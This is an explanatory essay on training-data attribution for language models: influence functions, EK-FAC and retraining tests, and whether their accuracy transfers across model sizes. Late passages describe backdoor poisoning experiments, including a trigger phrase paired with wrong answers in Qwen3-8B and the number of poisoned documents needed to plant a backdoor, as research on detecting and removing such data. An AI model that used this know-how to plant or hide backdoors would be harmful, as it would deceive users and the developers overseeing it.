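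Some of the problems asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers differed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the documents' influence scores for two slope problems had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions. Similar wording explains little of this, because the slope problems had a correlation of only 0.05 with a similarly worded question that already gave the slope. But for linear equations in the larger model, superficial similarity could explain most of the correlation.

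Many of the top documents described a procedure, such as a formula or computer code for finding a slope. At least one document with such a formula or code ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Documents containing the answer to a mathematics problem appeared in the top 500 for only 7.4% of the smaller model's problems and none of the larger model's. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn general procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers they have seen.

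For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. This drop is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the larger model's questions were more obscure. One was about when the Beinecke Library opened, and a sample of five million documents could easily miss the few that give the date.

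The two models' scores were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across 36 shared prompts. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in the same words. Ruis and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that the larger model relies on very different training data. If they are right, scores can fail almost completely to transfer between models only five times apart in size.

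But the correlation covers all five million documents, and most of them probably have so little influence that errors outweigh it. The two models' rankings agreed more at the top. Their top-100 lists included 20 different documents that explained how to calculate a slope. Eighteen appeared for the smaller model and eight for the larger one, so at least six appeared for both. Chance alone would almost never produce that overlap among five million documents. The researchers made these lists after dividing each score by the size of the document's gradient, which removes some noise.

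The larger model's scores also seem to have been noisier. Irrelevant documents appeared more often in its rankings, and the top document for one slope problem was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. To save memory, Ruis and colleagues approximated the curvature more coarsely for this model, splitting each of EK-FAC's matrices into four blocks instead of two. On a 124-million-parameter model, using four blocks instead of two lowered the correlation with the full calculation only from 0.95 to 0.93, but they didn't measure the effect at 35 billion parameters.

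### Do larger models rely more on documents that state the fact?

Chang and colleagues found that as their models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, the sentences that TrackStar ranked highest more often stated the queried fact. The same happened as each model trained on more text. This at first seems to contradict the idea that larger models draw on more abstract examples, since a sentence that states the fact is about as literal as a source can be.

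The findings are compatible if larger models depend less on shared words. For the Carleton College query, many passages only repeat "USA", and the one closest in meaning states the fact. For the "trade" query, no passage states the answer, so the passage closest in meaning is a discussion of how to design an AI agent's goals.

TrackStar could also have improved with model size just because the larger models had memorized more of the answers. The smallest model completed 16% of the factual prompts correctly and the largest 32%, and memorized answers are easier to trace.

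Even at 8 billion parameters, one extra training step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for the passages TrackStar chose. TrackStar's top passages also stated the fact less often when the fact was extremely common in the training text. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may learn such facts early, leaving only small gradients by the end of training. If much larger models learn many more facts this thoroughly, the trend could weaken or reverse.

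### The circularity problem

The passage about designing an AI agent's goals would look like a sensible source for the "trade" answer even if the 52-billion-parameter model had learned nothing relevant from it. It is therefore circular to treat sensible-looking passages as evidence that EK-FAC works at this size, and then use EK-FAC to show that large models learn from abstractly related text. The PBRF check at 810 million parameters doesn't solve this problem, because the claim is about what changes above that size.

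Both possibilities are bad news for extrapolating from small models, but in different ways:

- If the change is real, a small model's scores will often point to the wrong passages for a large model, so score transfer fails.
- If errors in EK-FAC produced the change, the method has become less accurate with size, so accuracy transfer fails.

Retraining results from smaller models help only a little in answering this question. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, then retrained it without the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. This is good evidence that EK-FAC finds useful fine-tuning examples at that size, but the experiment didn't test whether abstractly related pretraining text matters more to larger models.

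### Could something else explain the pattern?

Random errors in the scores probably can't explain this pattern, because they would mostly bring up unrelated passages, like the page about the eclipse. At 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues also ranked passages by the plain product of gradients, which matched the PBRF less well than EK-FAC did. The top passages had no noticeable connection to the queries. So if EK-FAC simply became less accurate, we would expect more irrelevant passages rather than passages on the same theme.

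However, a systematic error could produce this pattern. A passage's influence is summed over the model's layers, and different kinds of passage score highly in different layers. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle third of the largest model's layers, the most influential passages became more abstract. For the inflation query, the top passage discussed economic indicators other than the Consumer Price Index, which it no longer mentioned. When they counted only the lower or upper third, the top passages shared words with the answer.

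Suppose a passage with shared words gets a score of 3 from the outer layers and 1 from the middle ones, while a passage on the same theme gets 1 and 2.5. The totals are 4 and 3.5, so the passage with shared words ranks first. If an error in the curvature estimate doubles the middle layers' contribution, the totals become 5 and 6, and the order reverses. EK-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately, so such an error is possible, but no direct evidence shows that it happened.

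The choice of examples may also exaggerate the pattern. Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence came from very few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They calculated

√(sum of squared token influences) / (sum of absolute token influences)

and marked a passage as spurious if the result was above 2/3. If all the influence comes equally from two tokens, the result is 0.71 and the passage is left out. With three tokens it is 0.58 and the passage stays. This rule could hide matches on one or two words, and if it removed more of them from the large model's rankings, that model would look more abstract than it is. The researchers say it is unclear whether these passages reflect errors or real influence.

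But the pattern also appears across larger sets of passages. In one query, the assistant gave a comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. All of the small model's top 50 passages contained words from the query, such as "Nickelback", and had no deeper connection to it. The large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies.

### Does the choice of query matter?

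A third explanation concerns the quantity on which researchers measure the influence of training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that using the loss on a single example favours passages with similar wording, even when the researcher cares about a broader behaviour. In one case, a threatening answer to a question about revenge also mentioned privacy and the law, and ordinary influence functions linked it to training text about legal terms and tax relief.

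They replace the loss with

f = v · a

where a is the list of the model's internal activations at one layer and v is a direction that represents a concept, such as malice. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, the new scores pointed to text about criminality and conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters on data that was half harmful, then removing the examples each method ranked highest and retraining. Removing the examples chosen with the concept direction reduced bad behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. On a set of real conversations, the advantage was much smaller, and a simpler method that only measured activations along v did best overall.

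These experiments show that the choice of query can change how abstract the top passages look, even with the same model. Kowal and colleagues leave comparisons across model sizes to future work, but the bias towards shared words may shrink as models grow, because the factor of 1 − p in each token's gradient is smaller for words the model already expects. If a small model gives each word of a stock phrase a probability of 0.2 and a large model gives each 0.9, the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The phrase then contributes much less to the large model's query gradient, and harder parts of the answer contribute relatively more.

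This could matter for the "trade" query, because the answer came from an assistant larger than any of the four models that Grosse and colleagues studied. The smallest model might never have written that answer itself, so it could have given many of the words a low probability. The resulting scores could still be correct, but they would measure which passages made those words more likely, not how the small model learned to handle such a question. Ruis and colleagues avoided this problem by using each model's own answers, but as a result the scores for the two models were often based on different text.

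### Testing abstract influence by retraining

Researchers can avoid this circularity by removing the abstractly related text and retraining the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, training models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They wanted to know whether models learn a pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it.

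One pattern concerns words such as "themselves" when a clause separates them from the noun they refer to. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct, but the same sentence ending in "herself" is not. A sentence such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" shows that "themselves" goes with a plural subject, but it lacks the clause in the middle.

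The experiment had four steps:

1. Train five models on all the text, starting from different random parameters.
2. Use EK-FAC to score every training sentence by how much it helped the model prefer correct sentences to incorrect ones.
3. Discard the sentences that contain the pattern, according to a set of hand-written rules, and take the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remain. This is about 2.5% of the text.
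4. Remove those sentences and retrain, with the same starting parameters and the same data order. Then test the new model on pairs of sentences that played no part in the scoring.

The quantity they measured also reduces the bias that Kowal and colleagues describe. For each pair, let m be the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The loss is

−log(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

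The subtraction cancels much of the effect of words that both sentences share, and the researchers averaged the loss over 307 to 462 pairs per pattern, so no single sentence's wording dominated. The loss also gives more weight to difficult pairs, where m is low. The weight is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.018 at m = 4.

For all 15 patterns and all five models, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less than removing the selected ones, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result. Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on the target pattern but only 0.3 on the other patterns, so it didn't simply make the models worse at grammar in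 general.

The selected sentences also resembled the target pattern more in structure than in vocabulary. They met parts of its grammatical definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences, across the 11 patterns where this comparison was possible. Their word overlap with the test sentences was only 15% to 33% higher than the random sentences'.

This is strong evidence that EK-FAC can find influential text that doesn't contain the behaviour in question, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about the individual scores, because the researchers removed 60,000 sentences at once. The hand-written rules also missed some direct examples. For instance, "those products" shows the agreement between "those" and a plural noun, but "products" wasn't on the rule's list of nouns. The largest drops were generally for patterns the models had barely learned, which may be unusually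 easy to disrupt.

All the models in the experiment were the same size, so it doesn't show that abstraction grows with size. Dai and colleagues expect that the selected sentences might look different in larger models, but say that repeating the test at a larger scale would exceed their computing budget. Training their 275 models took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor). Calculating the influence scores took only 190 hours, on less powerful processors.

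A smaller version of the design could test the claim about size directly. Researchers could have a small and a large model each select a set of training sentences for the same pattern, then retrain the large model twice, leaving out a different set each time. If the large model learns from more abstract text, removing the set it selected should do more damage than removing the small model's set. If the large model's set looks more abstract only because of errors in EK-FAC, removing it should do no more damage than removing the small model's set, and probably less.

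For one pattern, this would take 20 training runs of the large model. Each of five starting points would need four runs: one on the full text, one without the first set, one without the second set, and one without a random set. A typical run took Dai and colleagues 23 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model ten times larger would need about 230 hours per run, or 4,600 hours in total. That is less time than their original experiment took, but the model would have only 670 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model Grosse and colleagues studied.

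## When is it reasonable to extrapolate a small-model result?

Extrapolating from small models is reasonable for decisions that can tolerate a lot of error, such as choosing between sources of training text. It is hard to justify when money or blame depends on a single document's score. Researchers disagree about the cases in between, partly because nobody has clearly measured how attribution accuracy changes over a wide range of model sizes.

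### Arguments for extrapolating

Small proxy models have predicted how larger models respond to different sources of text. This is one argument for using a small model's attribution scores for a large model, but it is weak evidence of how accurate a method is when run on the large model itself.

The ranking of the methods by accuracy should also hold at any model size, because the errors that separate them don't depend on size. SOURCE approximates MAGIC's full differentiation, and influence functions approximate it more roughly, with each approximation adding error. Quirke and colleagues generally advise researchers to choose the method closest to full differentiation that their compute and time allow. They think full differentiation may suit tasks that need very high accuracy, such as filtering biosecurity knowledge out of training data.

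However, tracing an example's effect through more of the training run can also add error, because the linear approximation errors that Deng and colleagues measured build up with each step. On a small image classifier, the correlation between their formula's predictions and the real effects was 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but 0.09 at 10⁻³, even though the formula matched the optimizer in both cases.

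Deng and colleagues then used the formula to select training data, scoring each example by its predicted effect a fixed number of steps later. The best horizon they tried was 25 steps at the lowest learning rate, 10 at the middle one and 5 at the highest. At the two higher rates, longer horizons led to worse selections. This weakens the rule that closer to full differentiation is always better, but it doesn't overturn the order that Quirke and colleagues found on GPT-2, because Deng and colleagues didn't test MAGIC, and selecting data during training is a different task from predicting the effect of removing it.

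They also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. On two small image classifiers, its rank correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If the estimate also works for language models, researchers could use it to see whether errors grow in a training run too large to repeat.

Some evidence suggests that attribution gets easier as models grow. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a scorer trained to find source documents from a model's internal activations. The scorer beat the best alternative by 17 to 27 points of recall@10 on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and by less on smaller ones. But its lead could also be larger because the other methods did worse on the larger models. Size is also not the only cause, since the lead differed by 10 points between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are nearly the same size.

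### Researchers who decline to extrapolate

*Traceprop* (2026) presents an attribution method that did as well as an existing one on a small model trained from scratch, but its developers don't claim it would do so on large language models. When they fine-tuned a pretrained model with LoRA on a task it could already partly do, every method they tried had an LDS near zero. They think this was because the model barely depended on any single fine-tuning example. That can't be true of all fine-tuning, since MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B with LoRA when Ilyas and Engstrom fixed every random choice.

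*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual components of a language model to training data. The researchers confirmed the results by retraining models with up to 160 million parameters. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they measured only how long the calculation took. The time grew roughly in proportion to model size, so the method is practical to run on larger models, but its accuracy on them is unknown.

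Researchers often tune a method against the same retrained models they use to test it, which is another reason for caution. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports an LDS of 0.11 for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the best result from a wide search over settings that relied on 100 retrained models. Nobody could tune the settings this way on a frontier model, so the method might be less accurate there even if model size itself made no difference.

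Still, declining to extrapolate a small-model result doesn't show that attribution is less accurate on larger models. If people used attribution only at sizes where someone had retrained the model many times to test its accuracy, they could never use it on a frontier model.

### Accurate at answering which question?

Li and colleagues argue that an attribution score has no definite right answer until researchers specify three things:

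- **Behaviour:** what they measure on the query, such as its loss or the probability of one word.
- **Intervention:** what they do to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
- **Training process:** how the model responds, such as retraining from scratch or taking one extra step.

The influence of an example is then the average change in the behaviour:

influence = average of [B(changed model) − B(original model)]

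where B is the measured behaviour. Two methods can both calculate this exactly and still rank the same examples differently, because they specified different things.

Two rankings of training passages by influence can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure influence differently. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose "USA" and "Canada" are the only options and both have a logit of 0, so each has a probability of 50%. Training on passage A raises the logit of "USA" by 1 and that of "Canada" by 2. Training on passage B raises the logit of "USA" by 0.5 and leaves that of "Canada" unchanged. A ranks first by logit because it raises the logit of "USA" more than B does. But B ranks first by probability, because it raises the probability of "USA" to 62% while A lowers it to 27%.

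Li and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in their classifier of clothing images. They ranked training examples by their effect on the query's loss and then by their effect on its logit, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.41. This correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

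The choice of intervention can matter even more. In the same classifier, removing an example and slightly increasing its weight gave almost the same ranking (correlation 0.98), but in a small neural network the correlation was close to zero. A substitute that works in a simple model can therefore fail in a more complicated one, even when it is calculated correctly.

They also tested a language model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions. They poisoned 500 of these by pairing a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger in a harmless context and the right answer. When they used TracIn to rank examples by their influence on the logit of the wrong answer, 95% of the top 250 were poisoned, compared with only 57% when they used the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 500 examples in the logit ranking and retraining cut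 the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%, about the same as removing all the poisoned examples.

A researcher who compares a linear datamodeling score (LDS) for a small model with a tail-patch result for a large one has changed the intervention and the training process as well as the size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

Fixing the specification makes the comparison meaningful, but it doesn't show whether accuracy will hold. It does allow one low-compute check on a frontier model, which is to compare the rankings from two methods that estimate the same quantity. If the rankings disagree, at least one method is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both methods could make the same mistake.

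### Judging attribution by training decisions

Matlin and colleagues would judge attribution by whether it helps developers choose better pretraining data than other methods do at the same total cost. They propose using attribution to find a property that makes text useful, then building an ordinary filter for that property and testing it on new text. A developer could apply the filter to a much larger corpus without calculating more influence scores, so the scores wouldn't have to transfer.

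They outline an example test, though they haven't run it:

1. Train a model with 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and use attribution to find a promising property.
2. Build a filter for that property, and use it to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate collection of 20 billion.
3. Train a 1-billion-parameter model on the chosen text, at least three times with different random seeds.
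4. Compare it with models trained on text chosen by simpler methods, such as a quality classifier. These get extra training, or more attempts at finding a good mixture, to match the compute spent on attribution.

The fourth step sets a demanding standard because calculating gradients for 10 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training on them. If every model involved has 1 billion parameters, the competing methods would get nearly 10 billion extra training tokens for each checkpoint analysed, and the proposal calls for ten checkpoints. Counting all of this compute against one training run may be too strict, since a developer could reuse a good filter many times.

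Under the rule Matlin and colleagues propose, attribution fails at the scale being tested unless its filter beats the alternatives for two different abilities, such as social reasoning and mathematics. Failure could mean either that the influence scores were wrong or that the researchers misread what the top documents had in common, and the paper suggests retraining small models to find out which. Even if the filter improves the model, the explanation behind it could be wrong, and better training data wouldn't show that attribution had correctly identified the cause of a past answer.

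### A test across model sizes

Researchers could test accuracy transfer directly by measuring the LDS at several model sizes and trying to predict the next one:

1. Choose one method and one specification, and set a rule for the method's settings that doesn't require tuning at each size.
2. Train models of five sizes and calculate attribution scores for the same queries on each.
3. At the four smaller sizes, retrain 100 models on random subsets of the data and calculate the LDS.
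4. Fit a line to the LDS against the logarithm of training compute, and publish a prediction for the largest size.
5. Retrain the largest model 100 times and compare the result with the prediction.

They would also need to correct for random differences between runs and keep the mix of memorized and unmemorized queries the same.

Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute. The last column assumes 1,000 processors running at the speed used earlier for GPT-2.

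| Parameters | One run | 100 retrainings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 minutes |
| 320 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 50 minutes |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² | 8 hours |
| 3.2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 days |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 weeks |

The largest model size accounts for 90% of the total compute. Testing MAGIC on 50 queries would more than double that total, because each query takes as much compute as several training runs.

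A university couldn't easily afford the 100 retrainings at 10 billion parameters in the last row, but a frontier developer could. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer. The retrainings would take about 1.2% of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the retrainings would take 0.24% of that. An outside estimate from chip counts, in *my picture of the present in ai*, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ operations.

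One hundred retrainings give only a rough estimate for a single query. If the measured correlation is 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. Averaging over queries narrows the interval, but less than it would if every query had its own set of retrained models. With 100 retrainings instead of 400, Quirke and colleagues' intervals for EK-FAC and SOURCE would be about twice as wide, or ±0.03 and ±0.08. The test could then detect a fall in EK-FAC's LDS from 0.26 to 0.20 between two model sizes, but could miss an equally large fall in SOURCE's.

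If each of the five measurements had an error of ±0.03 and the trend were a straight line, the prediction for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have an error of only about ±0.06. The bigger risk is that the trend bends. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used gradients to look for the training data behind a loss of safety in Qwen2.5-Coder models. The score, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.507 at 500 million parameters to 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion. A line fitted to these four scores against the logarithm of model size predicts about 0.61 at 32 billion, but the actual score was 0.552. The drop may be partly noise, since all of these scores are close to chance, but there was no sign of it in the first four.

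A successful prediction at 10 billion parameters would be good evidence about somewhat larger models, but weaker evidence about a run with 8,000 times as much compute. Frontier models also train on more tokens relative to their size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed about 670 tokens per active parameter, so a second series of retrainings at that ratio would help. One hundred of these retrainings at 1 billion parameters would take about 4 × 10²³ operations.

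### How much error can each use tolerate?

Choosing between data sources tolerates the most error, because random errors in the scores of individual documents average out. Suppose documents from one source are on average 0.1 more useful than those from another, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing one document from each source would favour the better source only 53% of the time. With 10,000 documents from each, the difference would be about seven times its standard error. But consistent errors don't average out. A method that overrates short texts will overrate a source full of them, however many documents it scores. Developers can catch some of these mistakes with a trial training run before committing to a source.

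Some error is also acceptable when investigating a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour if researchers can remove the suspected examples and repeat the fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues did. But success at finding planted examples can be misleading. *Traceprop* reports that comparing the model's internal activations detected a backdoor better than any version of its attribution method, because the trigger was so distinctive. In Li and colleagues' test, where harmless examples also contained the trigger, comparing activations wrongly flagged those examples about twice as often as random selection did.

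Missed documents matter more when filtering out dangerous knowledge, because a small number may be enough to teach it. If 5,000 documents teach something dangerous and a method finds 90% of them, 500 remain. Souly and colleagues needed half that many poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, although ordinary documents may have less effect than ones designed for an attack.

Paying authors in proportion to their influence requires accurate effect sizes, which the LDS doesn't test. It compares only rankings, so multiplying all of one query's scores by ten leaves it unchanged. If two authors are each responsible for one of two equally valuable answers, each should get half the money. But if the method overstates influence on the first answer tenfold, the first author gets 91%. Chen and colleagues, in their work on reducing MAGIC's compute, treat recovering effect sizes and predicting retrained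 models as separate goals, and find that the best measurements for one are not the best for the other.

Even exact attribution scores wouldn't settle how much to pay each author, because choosing a scoring rule is partly a question of fairness, which accuracy tests don't measure. For example, if two authors state the same fact and either text is enough to teach it, leave-one-out scoring would give both authors zero. The Shapley value, which averages a text's contribution over every order in which the texts could be added, would give each author half the credit. Quirke and colleagues note that calculating it exactly would require retraining on every possible subset of the corpus.

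Attribution has the least room for error when it is used to blame a single document for an answer, because errors can't average out across documents. This use also faces the hardest conditions, since a frontier model's corpus contains many repeated facts and distracting documents, which lowered accuracy in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Deleting one ordinary document usually has too small an effect to confirm by retraining, so blame based on its attribution score would be almost impossible to check. A long passage that the model copied word for word from a single source would be much better evidence, and can be found with a text search alone.
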